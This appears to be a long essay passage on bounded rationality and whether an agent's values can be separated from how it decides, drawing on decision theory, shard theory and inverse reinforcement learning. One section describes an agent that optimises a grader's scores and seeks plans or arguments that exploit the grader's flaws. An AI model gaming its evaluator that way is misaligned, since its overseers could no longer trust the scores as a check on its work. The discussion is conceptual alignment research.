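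*Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) presents a later model with a similar result. When examining more evidence takes moderate effort, the decision-maker looks at a second piece only if the first contradicts her opinion. As a result, she often confirms what she already thought, even though she updates her beliefs correctly on everything she reads and has no wish to be proved right.

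A preference for the familiar could produce the same behaviour. A professor might keep her health plan because she likes what she is used to, and a reader might avoid evidence because she enjoys being sure. The models show only that a penalty on thinking is enough to produce this behaviour.

### A price per unit of information

Halpern and Pass leave open how to measure complexity. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, proposed a definite measure, borrowing their mathematics from physics. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, give a short statement of the model. The agent starts with a default distribution p₀, which gives the probability that it would choose each option without deliberating. Deliberation changes these probabilities to p, and the agent's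 final probabilities are those that maximise

F(p) = Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log( p(x)/p₀(x) )

The first sum is expected utility, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from p₀. The divergence is zero if the agent keeps its default probabilities, p₀, and grows as p moves away from them. The penalty for each unit of divergence is 1/β, so a high β means that thinking carries a small penalty.

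At the best p, moving a little probability from one option to another cannot help. The marginal value of probability must therefore be the same for every option:

U(x) − (1/β)[ log( p(x)/p₀(x) ) + 1 ] = constant

Rearranging this gives log( p(x)/p₀(x) ) = βU(x) + another constant, and therefore

p(x) = p₀(x)e^(βU(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(x)e^(βU(x)) over all options and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

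Suppose an agent has two options, with U(a) = 1 and U(b) = 0, and chooses a only 10% of the time by default. With β = 1, the numerators are 0.1 × e, or about 0.272, for a and 0.9 for b. The agent therefore chooses a with probability 0.272/1.172, or about 0.23. Deliberation raises its expected utility from 0.1 to 0.23, with a penalty of about 0.07. Choosing a with certainty would raise expected utility to 1, but the penalty would be log 10, or about 2.3. As β falls towards zero, the agent returns to its default, and as β grows, it approaches an exact maximiser.

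The penalty for diverging from the default need not reflect something the agent dislikes. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) derives the same formula for an agent that maximises expected utility alone, but whose policy cannot diverge from the default by more than a fixed amount. Here β is only the number that makes the solution satisfy the limit. If the limit in the example is about 0.07 units, the agent again chooses a with probability 0.23, even though it doesn't mind thinking.

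The two agents would behave differently if the stakes rose. If U(a) rises from 1 to 2, the agent that loses a fixed amount of utility per unit of deliberation finds more deliberation worthwhile and chooses a with probability 0.45. The agent with the fixed limit was already as likely to choose a as its limit allowed, so it stays at 0.23. Lieder and Griffiths reported that people shift towards better options as payments rise. An agent that loses utility by deliberating would do the same, although real limits may also be somewhat flexible.

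Game theorists have long modelled both agents that lose utility when they compute and agents with fixed limits on computation. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) traces the first approach to Ariel Rubinstein and the second to Abraham Neyman. It also describes work by Andrea Wilson, whose agents had a limited number of internal states but lost no utility by using them. Her agents could also reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, so such disagreement is not evidence that thinking belongs in the utility function.

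### Running out of time

Ortega and Lee go further and assume that the agent does not reason about the resources that deliberation uses. It tries to maximise ordinary expected utility but runs out of resources, so to an outside observer it appears to be maximising F. On this interpretation, only U describes what the agent wants, and the second sum describes how the agent's limits affect its choices.

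*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a search procedure that illustrates this. The agent draws an option at random from its default distribution and decides, partly by chance, whether the option is good enough. If not, it draws another. Suppose it always accepts a, accepts b with probability 1/e, about 0.37, and puts rejected options back. On each draw, it has a 10% chance of drawing and accepting a, and a 33% chance of drawing and accepting b. The chance that it ends with a is therefore 0.1/(0.1 + 0.33), which is 0.23 again. With β = 10, it would reject b almost every time and need about ten draws on average.

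This agent is a satisficer with a partly random standard. Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar search through a million options, in which stricter standards led to better choices but required more draws, with diminishing returns. The number of draws depended on how common good options were, so adding more options in the same proportions didn't change it. The searching agent doesn't compute a divergence or need a preference about it, yet in the two-option example its policy is exactly the one that maximises F. Although F includes a penalty for divergence, this agent fits the view that a procedure is only a means at least as well as the view that agents have preferences about how they decide.

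### Mistaking a default for a taste

The default distribution raises a related problem. One can make the agent's initial leaning towards b part of its utility function by defining

U′(x) = U(x) + (1/β) log p₀(x)

and replacing the old default with a uniform one, which favours neither option. With β = 1, U′(a) is 1 + log 0.1, or about −1.30, and U′(b) is log 0.9, or about −0.11. The rewritten agent appears to prefer b, and it chooses a with the same probability as before, 0.23. No record of choices made at this price could distinguish the two descriptions.

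They differ once β changes. The table gives the probability of choosing a when U′ keeps the values calculated at β = 1.

| β | Original agent | Rewritten agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.000006 |

When thinking takes fewer resources, each agent is better able to get what its utility function ranks highest, which is a for the original agent and b for the rewritten one. Someone who mistook the original agent's habit for a preference would predict its present choices perfectly, but would wrongly expect it to choose b more often if given a faster computer. They would also serve it badly if they chose b on its behalf.

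Economists have found a similar equivalence in models of inattention, where learning what the options are worth takes attention. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, show that choices in these models depend on the true payoffs and on what the person believed beforehand. In an earlier draft (2011), they say that an option's attractiveness before any learning "shifts its perceived value", much as log p₀ does in U′. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, extend the equivalence to many other measures of information cost, and summarise a person's prior information as a fixed set of utilities. Their result holds for a given prior, so if the person's prior beliefs change, the same utilities may no longer describe her choices, even if her tastes stay the same.

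### Caring about the manner of deciding

Some preferences about deciding have nothing to do with saving effort. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen imagines a guest at a garden party who can see which chair is the most comfortable. She would be delighted if the host put her in it, but she won't rush to take it herself. If we describe the outcomes only by who sits where, she seems to want the chair when the host chooses but not when she does. Sen solves this by including the process of choice in the outcomes. "The host gave me the best chair" and "I grabbed the best chair" are then different outcomes, and she ranks the first above a plain chair and the second below it.

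Finding the best chair takes no effort, so a penalty for thinking cannot explain why she leaves it. Her preference depends on who makes the choice. Other preferences depend on which options are available. Someone who likes mangoes more than apples may refuse to take the last mango from a bowl, so she takes a mango when there are two but an apple when there is only one mango. This violates standard choice theory if the outcomes are just "I eat a mango" and "I eat an apple", because removing a mango she didn't take shouldn't make her choose an apple. The pattern is consistent with the theory if "I take the last mango" is a separate outcome.

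Another of Sen's reasons for attending to the act of choice, unrelated to tastes, is that an agent may have to choose before it has finished judging its options. A donkey between two haystacks may have no view on which is better, but either is better than starving. Sen calls an agent a maximiser if it chooses an option when it judges no available alternative to be better, so the donkey maximises by eating either haystack, without having to establish that it is the best. We can infer little from its choice about how it compares the haystacks, and nothing about whether it likes unfinished deliberation. A bounded agent that stops because time has run out is in a similar position.

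Sen's examples concern who chooses and from what, not search methods, but the argument extends easily to procedures. A crossword solver may value working from the clues, and a family may want to settle on a holiday by talking it over even if a travel agent could guess the result. Halpern and Pass's framework can represent some of these preferences. It allows utility to rise with complexity and to depend on other players' machines, so a player can be happy as long as his machine takes fewer steps than his rival's. A single number for complexity would not capture the crossword solver's preference, since looking up the answers and guessing them might take equally long.

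### If thinking became free

To tell whether an agent follows a procedure to save effort or because it prefers to decide that way, one can ask what it would want if the alternatives took no effort. The professor who kept her old plan to avoid the paperwork would welcome a free and accurate comparison of all the plans, and would switch if a better one turned up. An agent may even pay for such help. Halpern and Pass imagine a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits and a valuable secret inside. Learning the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret, but it cuts the number of combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million. Similarly, people buy books on speed-reading and companies pay for faster algorithms. These purchases are hard to explain if the buyers are attached to their slow methods.

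With unlimited computing power, the guest at the party would still leave the best chair alone, and the crossword solver would still refuse the answers. The solver might see the whole solution at once and have nothing left to enjoy, but she would still have her preference even if she could no longer satisfy it.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma complicates the test, because a player may have strategic reasons to keep the penalty for counting rounds. If one player gets a free round counter and the other keeps playing tit-for-tat, the player with the counter gains 2 in the last round. If both get counters and both know it, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout, so each gets −3 in every round instead of 3. They might therefore agree to ban counters. Neither enjoys losing count, but both benefit from the cooperation that the penalty makes possible. To find out what a player values about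 deciding, one should therefore ask whether that player would want the penalty removed if everyone else behaved as before.

Mental effort is a harder case, because a person may find concentration unpleasant even when she has plenty of time. She then has a real preference about what happens inside her while she decides, and a faster brain wouldn't remove it if every step still hurt. She would still be glad to get the answer without the effort. Her dislike of effort explains why she uses quick methods, but she isn't attached to them, and a friend who enjoys arithmetic can use a slower and better method for her.

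A delegate should therefore ignore the time and effort that thinking took the person it acts for, and count only its own, but it should respect her wishes about how to decide. Copying her choices does not always do this. The guest takes a plain chair whenever she chooses for herself, so a host who went by her past choices would give her a plain chair, even though she would have been delighted with the comfortable one.

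## The view that values cannot be separated from the way an agent decides

The guest wants the comfortable chair without having to grab it. The host can please her because she has this want, and he could find out about it by asking. Some writers doubt that a bounded agent always has wants like this, which are fixed independently of how it chooses. They think no utility function underlies the agent's choices, not even one that covers how it decides. In their view, the agent's values consist partly of how it notices options, which ones it considers and which it rejects.

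An argument against utility functions is not enough to establish this view, which also needs a reason to think that the way an agent searches is part of its values. An agent's values might be a ranking of outcomes with gaps in it, which no utility function can represent, and still be separate from how the agent searches.

### Values as influences on decisions

Alex Turner (2022), in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, gives a reason for this view by defining a value as an influence on decisions. Someone who values candy has thousands of small mental rules formed by past rewards. One rule makes her reach for candy when she sees it. Another makes her plan how to get some if she is hungry, has low blood sugar and already has a half-formed plan that would put candy within reach. A third makes her mouth water when she hears the word. Turner calls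 a cluster of such rules a "shard". If she lost the third rule, or the others became slightly weaker, she would still value candy.

A shard takes a state of mind and returns a push towards certain actions or thoughts, whereas a utility function scores outcomes. Turner therefore calls "maximise this person's value for candy" a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as taking the square root of a name. Trying to make the neurons in the person's candy shard fire as strongly as possible would probably produce some strange stimulus rather than a future with lots of candy. Turner admits that the complaint is a little pedantic, because people who talk about maximising someone's values usually mean doing something as good as possible by that person's standards.

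The complaint is correct about shards, but it doesn't show that she lacks a utility function, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions concern only her preferences. Her shards would rule out a utility function only if they led her to choose in ways that break those conditions, which they may well do. If she goes out for candy on days when someone mentions it and stays at home on otherwise identical days, a fixed ranking of outcomes can't explain the difference unless it includes what people mentioned. A defender of separation would say that the mention reminded her of an option she already liked, whereas Turner considers being open to such reminders part of liking candy.

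### A child who wants good ratings and a child who wants to work

Turner contrasts two ways of motivating an agent. In one, a grader scores plans, and the agent aims only to find a plan with a high score. In the other, the agent's values influence which plans it thinks of and pursues. In his example, a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school could make him care only about doing what she would rate as hard work and good behaviour, or she could make him care about working hard and behaving well.

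At first, the two versions of the boy act alike. The boy who wants high ratings imagines how his mother would score each plan, and the plans that score well involve studying. The boy who wants to work hears his friends discussing a video game and expects to daydream about it in maths, so he finds an excuse to walk away.

The two boys behave more differently as they become cleverer. Suppose the mother is attracted to the gym teacher and, without realising it, rates plans more highly if they involve him. The boy who wants high ratings discovers this and spends less time on his homework and more in the gym. If he became clever enough, he would look for an argument that would persuade her to give any plan full marks. He is not making a mistake by his own standard, since he wants high ratings. The boy who wants to work may misjudge a plan too, but he has no reason to look for plans that would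 fool him, because being fooled would lead to less work.

The number of plans an agent considers also matters. An extra option can never harm an exact maximiser, but an agent that evaluates plans imperfectly can do worse by considering more of them. Suppose one plan in a thousand is worthless but, through a flaw in the scoring, scores higher than any sound plan. An agent that picks the best-scoring of 5 random plans has about a 0.5% chance of picking a worthless one. With 10,000 plans, the chance is more than 99.9%. Decision theorists call this effect the optimiser's curse. Turner expects an agent that can think about its own thinking to foresee it and avoid searching where its judgement is unreliable, so that the limits on its search help it get what it cares about.

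But we would also expect this if procedures were only means to an end. An agent whose estimates contain errors may get better results from a cautious search, just as a mail sorter may get better results from running a quick network first. Utility functions can also express a difference between the two boys, since one ranks outcomes by his mother's ratings and the other by the work he does.

Turner's sketch of a program for the second kind of agent, one that values diamonds, also separates a score from a search method. The program starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five changes, predicts their consequences, and accepts a change if its diamond shard gives the new consequences a higher value than the old ones. It repeats this until it finds no more improvements. Turner calls the sketch preliminary and says that it leaves a lot out, but a programmer could replace its search method and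 keep the score. A commenter on the essay added that the objection applies mainly to simple, fixed graders facing an enormous range of plans. A grader built from a billion remembered examples could lose a few of them and work as well as before, much like a shard.

### A utility function the agent cannot evaluate

Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) stays much closer to standard decision theory. Demski argues against a view he calls "reductive utility", which assumes that a world is a complete physical description of the universe, that a rational agent's utility function gives every world a number, and that some program can compute that number to any desired accuracy. The last assumption is appealing because an agent that is itself a program would seem to need a utility function it can compute.

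Demski's counterexample is an agent with a button that it may push on any day. Pushing it is worth 10, no matter when, and never pushing it is worth −10. We can write each world as an endless string of digits, with 0 for a day without a push and 1 for a day with one. Suppose a program could compute the utility of every world to within 1. Given a string of nothing but zeros, it would have to print a number close to −10 and stop. By then it would have read only finitely many days, say 1,000. If the agent instead first pushes the button on day 1,001, the program reads the same thousand zeros and prints the same number, but the correct answer is 10. So no such program exists, although the preference is easy to understand.

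One could conclude that nobody can really have this preference, or that an agent can have a utility function that it has no way to evaluate. Demski suggests starting instead from the agent's own expectations about events, using a framework from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. An event is anything the agent can think about, such as "I push the button this week", and need not settle every fact about the universe. Each event A has a probability and a desirability V(A), which must fit together as follows for any other event B:

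V(A) = P(B given A) × V(A and B) + P(not B given A) × V(A and not B)

This equation follows from the utilities of worlds in the usual theory, but here it is a basic requirement, and there may be no complete worlds at all. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

Suppose the agent with the button starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never push it, 1/4 that it will first push it on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. If day 1 passes without a push, the probability of never pushing rises to 2/3 and expected utility falls to about −3.3. After a second day without a push, they are 4/5 and −6. The agent can do this arithmetic without evaluating an endless string of zeros. Since pushing the button now is worth 10, the agent will push it at once.

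The choice is harder if there is some benefit to waiting. Suppose a push on day n is worth 10 − 1/n. Pushing tomorrow is always better than pushing today, so there is no best day, but never pushing is still the worst outcome. Demski approaches such problems with logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. An agent that uses it may revise its expectations in any way that doesn't let others exploit them too easily through bets. The agent then has no utility function, only a quantity that it is uncertain about and keeps re-estimating. Demski acknowledges that such an agent might put off the push forever while still believing that it would eventually stop waiting. He thinks its designers might strongly object to this.

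Vanessa Kosoy, another agent-foundations researcher, replied in the comments on the essay that expectations can also be impossible to compute. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random on the first day, and the button goes down on day n if that program halts after exactly n steps. A computer can easily simulate this day by day. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts, and no algorithm can compute that number to every desired accuracy. Kosoy also doubted that anyone needs utility functions that no program can compute. She added that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework leaves out how an agent forms its propositions and how observations should change their desirability.

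Kosoy's example shows that starting from expectations does not always avoid the problem. But even if Demski is right about computability, his argument only weakly supports the claim that values and procedures are inseparable. The agent with the button could leave a friend a note saying "push this some day, it doesn't matter when", and the friend would know exactly what it valued. No program can evaluate the agent's utility function in every world, but the function is simple to state and does not depend on how the agent deliberates. The bag-fillers have the opposite problem, since they can add up the value of any bundle but may not be able to find the best one.

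Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a preference that fits a bounded agent better. Someone might prefer road networks that allow a round trip through all the cities below a certain cost. Checking this is a version of the travelling-salesman problem, so in practice she would have to judge large networks by some rough method. A defender of separation would say that she values cheap round trips and estimates them imperfectly. Someone who rejects separation could say that the rough method is part of her preference if she has never judged a network any other way.

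### Preferences formed while deciding

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that human preferences derive from reasons. A preference only ranks one option above another, without indicating why. The reasons draw on concepts such as beauty, health, honesty and helpfulness, and applying these concepts takes computation. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, you have to estimate what the other person was trying to do and then work out whether the action made it easier.

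They propose modelling a human decision in three stages. First, separate evaluation procedures, one for each value, rank or score the options. A commensuration procedure then weighs these results against each other in light of the situation and produces an overall ranking, which may have gaps. Finally, a decision procedure uses that ranking to choose an action.

One example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She values both freedom and security, but they favour different choices. She may have no settled view, waiting to be uncovered by deliberation, of how much of one she would give up for the other. If she talks to her parents, she may come to give more weight to security, and if she talks to a journalist, to freedom. A utility function fitted to her final choice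 would imply that she had a ranking from the beginning.

On this account, an observer who knew all of an agent's past choices could still fail to predict what she would prefer in a new situation, because the choices don't reveal how she applies and weighs her values. A delegate would also need to understand how she does this. This is the best of the three arguments for including some of the agent's thinking in her values, because weighing freedom against security differently would amount to caring about them differently.

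This view does not extend to all of a person's thinking. The model has a separate decision stage, and someone who had completed the first two stages could hand the ranking to a friend with a better search method. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favour the kind of resource-rational analysis that Lieder and Griffiths describe, and link a person's preferences to how she would act if she were more thoughtful, reflective and informed. She could therefore be wrong about her own preferences because she hasn't thought enough. On their account, some procedures are part of what a person values, while others only help her pursue it.

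### How an agent can be wrong by its own lights

People criticise their own ways of deciding. The woman who walked along the highway might do so when she later thinks of the park. Those who separate values from the way an agent decides hold that such criticism needs a standard outside the decision procedure, and that a utility function supplies one.

Vivek Hebbar proposed a version of this idea in an exchange that Turner reprints. Suppose an agent is loyal to an ideal utility function that it cannot compute, and uses a rough internal evaluator as a substitute. The agent can use this evaluator to score the plan "search everything and take whatever I score highest". Because the evaluator is rough, some plan probably scores highly on it but badly on the ideal function, so the search plan gets a low score. For the same reason, the agent would accept a replacement evaluator that it expected to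 be closer to the ideal. Under Hebbar's proposal, "improving my judgement" has a clear meaning, which is bringing the evaluator closer to the ideal function.

Turner replies that an agent has no second source of caring behind its shards and is "shards all the way down, and all the way up". An agent that values diamonds refuses the unlimited search because it predicts that the search would lead to fewer diamonds, and it needs no ideal function to predict this. The same explanation can apply to the walker. Her liking for parks influences her whenever a park comes to mind, and on this occasion none did. When she later thinks of the park, the same liking makes her regret the highway, so she can criticise one part of the way she decides using only another part.

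This works well for oversights, but is less clear when the influences conflict. Turner imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes angry and abusive towards his wife. When he is elsewhere, he avoids the house and tries to get rid of the anger. By Turner's definition, the anger is one of his values, since it influences his decisions. Outside the house the man regards it as a fault, but inside he may regard his usual patience as weakness. If values are only influences, we need a reason to give more weight to his judgement outside the house. Turner can say that kindness affects far more of the man's life and guides his plans for what sort of person to become. That explains why kindness is likely to win, but not why the anger was a mistake. A utility function that favoured kindness would settle this only by assuming that the man's true values are the ones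 he has outside the house.

### Becoming more coherent

Even if people have no utility function now, they might acquire one by becoming more consistent. A commenter on Turner's essay argued that this happens as a thinking agent matures. Suppose the boy who values hard work moves to a tropical island, where his lessons are recorded and his grandmother bakes cakes all day. Few of his classroom habits will operate there. He can still work hard if he recognises that this was the purpose of those habits, makes it an explicit goal, and watches for new distractions. Similarly, someone who dislikes spiders may accept a bet to sleep in a haunted house because she never pictures a spider there. If avoiding spiders is an explicit goal, she can check the plan for them first. The commenter expected a highly capable agent to identify all its goals in this way and combine them into a single utility function.

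Another commenter replied that existing influences would still determine the choice. The boy adopts the goal only because something in him already favours hard work, and noticing that a plan involves spiders makes no difference to someone who doesn't mind them. Working out a utility function may also be a poor use of an agent's time. Someone who values time with her family would serve that value badly by spending years ranking every possible state of the world by how good the family time in it was.

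Decision theorists argue more formally that agents should become coherent because they might otherwise suffer losses. Suppose the would-be emigrant prefers the free country with a small grant to the free country without it, but can't rank either against the secure country. If she starts with the grant, she might give up freedom and the grant for security, and later give up security for freedom alone, losing the grant for nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Johan Gustafsson uses this type of argument to show that rational preferences have no gaps. They endorse Elliott Thornley's answer that an agent can avoid the loss by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The emigrant would refuse the free country without the grant because she had already given up the free country with it.

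Under her rule, whether she gives up security for freedom depends on her earlier choices, so her ranking of the options doesn't by itself determine what she does. The rule is part of her procedure, but she may follow it only to avoid ending up with less than she could have had. In that case, the rule is a means to what she values. Her preferences can therefore have permanent gaps and still be separate from her procedure.

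Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an intelligent agent need not become an expected-utility maximiser. They add that calculating the best choice is intractable for many utility functions, so a bounded agent might do better not to try. They also argue that useful systems can have consistent preferences within one task without ranking everything else. This seems a sound reply to the claim that capable agents *must* become maximisers, though some may do so anyway if they find a single explicit goal useful or admire consistency.

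The resulting utility function might still not describe what the agent valued before. The first commenter imagined a kind person who tries to cheer people up, be a good friend and avoid killing. She combines these into the single aim of maximising total happiness, and then does terrible things in pursuit of it. She has become more coherent, but her old friends would probably say that her values had changed. She could have combined the same commitments differently, for example by never killing and cheering people up only within that limit. Her earlier habits and feelings did not determine which she would choose, so she cannot simply have had her new utility function all along.

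## The view that the line between values and procedure is drawn by the observer

On the fourth view, the observer decides how much of an agent's behaviour comes from what it wants and how much from how it chooses. The earlier views all hold that something in the agent settles this, even if nobody can find out what. The fourth view denies that, so whether the kind person's values changed when she adopted her new aim depends on where the observer draws the line.

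The most exact argument for this view comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to work out what an agent wants from what it does. Researchers in this field describe wants by a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the agent's utility is the total reward it collects over time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add a planner, which is a function that turns a reward function into a policy. All the agent's skill, biases and computational limits go into the planner, so it is the formal counterpart of the procedure. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then

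p(R) = π

and the pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never come up. Watching for longer can't help her, because she can already predict every action. She only has to decide which compatible pair describes the agent.

### One situation, two actions

At least three descriptions fit an agent that only ever chooses between going left and going right, and always goes left.

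| What the agent wants | How it chooses | What it does | What a helper should do for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| to go left | as well as possible | goes left | go left |
| to go right | as badly as possible | goes left | go right |
| nothing | goes left whatever it wants | goes left | either |

The planners differ in what the agent would do if it wanted something else. For example, the good chooser would go right if it wanted to, while the indifferent one would still go left. To test this by changing what the agent wants, an observer would first have to know which changes inside the agent alter its wants rather than its planner.

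Suppose there are only three possible wants: left, right and nothing. A planner assigns a direction, left or right, to each want, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners and 24 pairs of a planner with a want. Seeing the agent go left rules out half the pairs. In the remaining 12, the agent wants to go left in 4, wants to go right in 4 and wants nothing in 4. Unless we already think some planners are more likely than others, we have learned nothing about what it wants.

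Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem extends this to any number of situations and actions. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function. The second part of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function, which is true by definition. Behaviour therefore rules out some planners but no reward functions. For example, the value-per-weight agent's policy is compatible with wanting full bags, empty bags or bags with an even number of items.

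### How badly a helper could do

A helper who can't tell what the agent wants might look for a policy that is at least fairly safe. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that none exists, using a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved for agents that observe a corrupted version of their reward. The regret of a policy is the difference between its value and the value of the best policy:

Reg(π, R) = V(best policy for R, R) − V(π, R)

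Everitt and colleagues showed that for every policy π,

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R)

The maximum on the left is over all reward functions, and the maximum on the right is over all reward functions and all policies π′. Whatever the helper does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

Suppose rewards in the two-action case run from −1 to 1. The greatest possible loss is 2, which happens if the helper goes left when left is worth −1 and right is worth 1. A helper that always goes left can lose the full 2. One that tosses a fair coin loses 1 on average in the worst case, and no other policy has a better worst case.

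The bound doesn't show that the harmful reward function is likely. Most people would think it very unlikely that an agent wants to go right but unfailingly goes left. But to judge this, they must already have an opinion about which planners are probable, and they can't get one from the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that we can't infer what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

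### Why simplicity does not decide

When many theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that prints a description of it. For any policy π, they construct three "degenerate" pairs:

- (p_π, 0), an agent that wants nothing and has a planner that always produces π
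- (p_g, R_π), an agent that gets a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward
- (−p_g, −R_π), the same agent with both signs reversed, where −p is the planner that treats R as p would treat −R

The pair (p_g, R_π) describes a perfectly rational agent. If π is a person's policy, every slip and oversight is exactly what she wanted.

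To see why these pairs are simple, take the shortest program for any compatible pair (p, R). Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function produces a program for the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If all these instructions together have length c, then

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c, for every compatible pair (p, R)

No compatible pair, however simple, is therefore more than c shorter than a degenerate one.

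Reversing the signs also works on a sensible description. If (p, R) is compatible, so is (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel, and the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most a small constant. The value-per-weight agent becomes one that wants the bag to be worth as little as possible but reverses its goal before packing. A delegate who believed this would leave the bag empty instead of packing B and C, as they would under the ordinary description.

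Bounded agents have limited time, so a measure of complexity could count a program's running time as well as its length. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that (p_π, 0) would still be among the simplest pairs under this measure, because it takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. The other two degenerate pairs would be too, if the planner can read the program that computes the reward function. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a pair that uses one degenerate description in some situations and another in the rest.

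### What they prove and what they conjecture

How complex a description is depends on the programming language. In a language that abbreviates the sensible description of a person to "0", that description is the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which the extra instructions are short. Their proofs hold under that condition, but which languages count as reasonable is an open problem. They call these results semi-formal.

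They also claim that the sensible pair, which matches human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, is considerably more complex than the simplest pairs. This is a conjecture, and their arguments for it are qualitative. They cite an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's biases would have to include the size of such effects in every situation. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person, so a particular set of judgements seems to contain information that the behaviour doesn't. Finally, people have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for reading preferences off behaviour.

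These arguments show that the sensible pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest program for human behaviour, which is also complex. If people really do produce their behaviour by wanting things and pursuing them imperfectly, that shortest program might apply the sensible planner to the sensible reward function. The degenerate pairs would then contain this program plus a few instructions, so the sensible pair would be slightly simpler. A defender of the conjecture can reply that nobody has found a short way to calculate people's biases from their behaviour, which is some evidence that there isn't one.

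In the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra binary digit halves a description's probability, so a description ten digits shorter than another is about a thousand times more probable. But the proofs don't guarantee that the sensible pair is shorter than its reversal, and which of them is shorter can depend on the programming language used to describe them. It would be strange if the choice of language determined whether a person wanted to be happy or miserable.

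### Looking inside the agent

The theorems describe the agent only by its policy, not by the mechanism that produces it. An observer who can examine the mechanism has more evidence. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing, and in this hand the two goals are exact opposites.

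Suppose Alice's program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. She then seems to want the money. If the program instead estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is a half or less, she seems to want to lose. Both programs make the same move, but anyone reading them could tell them apart, provided the variable called "chance of winning" does represent that chance.

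In a later talk, Armstrong argued that labels like these largely determine which part of an agent we treat as its preferences. He described an agent in which observations feed into knowledge, knowledge influences preferences, and both lead to action. If you erased the labels from a diagram of this agent, he said, you could swap "knowledge" and "preferences" and the labels would still fit. Daniel Filan objected from the audience that a preference isn't just anything in the head that affects decisions, since preferring something should make you more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that we need a richer concept of preference. He said that knowing the agent's structure rules out a huge number of possibilities but still leaves too many.

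The value-per-weight bag-filler illustrates this. Its program divides, sorts and packs. It contains no step that reverses a goal, which is good evidence that the agent doesn't want an empty bag. But it never adds up a total either, so nothing in it corresponds to the total value of the bag. We can't tell from the program whether the agent wants a high total and pursues it crudely, or just likes packing items with high ratios.

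### One menu, two readings

Aronowitz argues in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* that the same difficulty affects models in psychology. Suppose a restaurant seems to offer two dishes, Xi'an noodles and eggplant, and you lean slightly towards the eggplant. Then you notice Lanzhou noodles on the menu. You have always liked these less than Xi'an noodles, so you won't order them, but now you lean towards the Xi'an noodles. As with Sen's mangoes, an option you don't take seems to have reversed your preference between two others, which would violate a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

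People make such reversals in experiments. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) discusses a study by Wedell in which people chose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15. Adding a 78% chance of $10 drew people towards the first gamble, and adding a 62% chance of $13 drew them towards the second. In each case, the added gamble offered a lower chance of a smaller prize than the gamble it drew people towards. People switched between the two original gambles in this way in about 20% of cases.

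Howes and colleagues argue that switching can be rational for someone who calculates imperfectly. It may be hard to work out what a gamble is worth but easy to see that it beats another in both respects, and that comparison is informative. Suppose each of three dishes is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to you, independently of the others, so each is worth 50 on average. If you learn only that the Xi'an noodles are better than the Lanzhou noodles, their average worth rises to about 67, while the eggplant's stays at 50. Howes and colleagues simulated a chooser that combined noisy calculations with such comparisons and took the option with the highest expected value. It reversed its preferences when its calculations were noisy, but not when they were exact. It also did better than a chooser that used noisy calculations alone.

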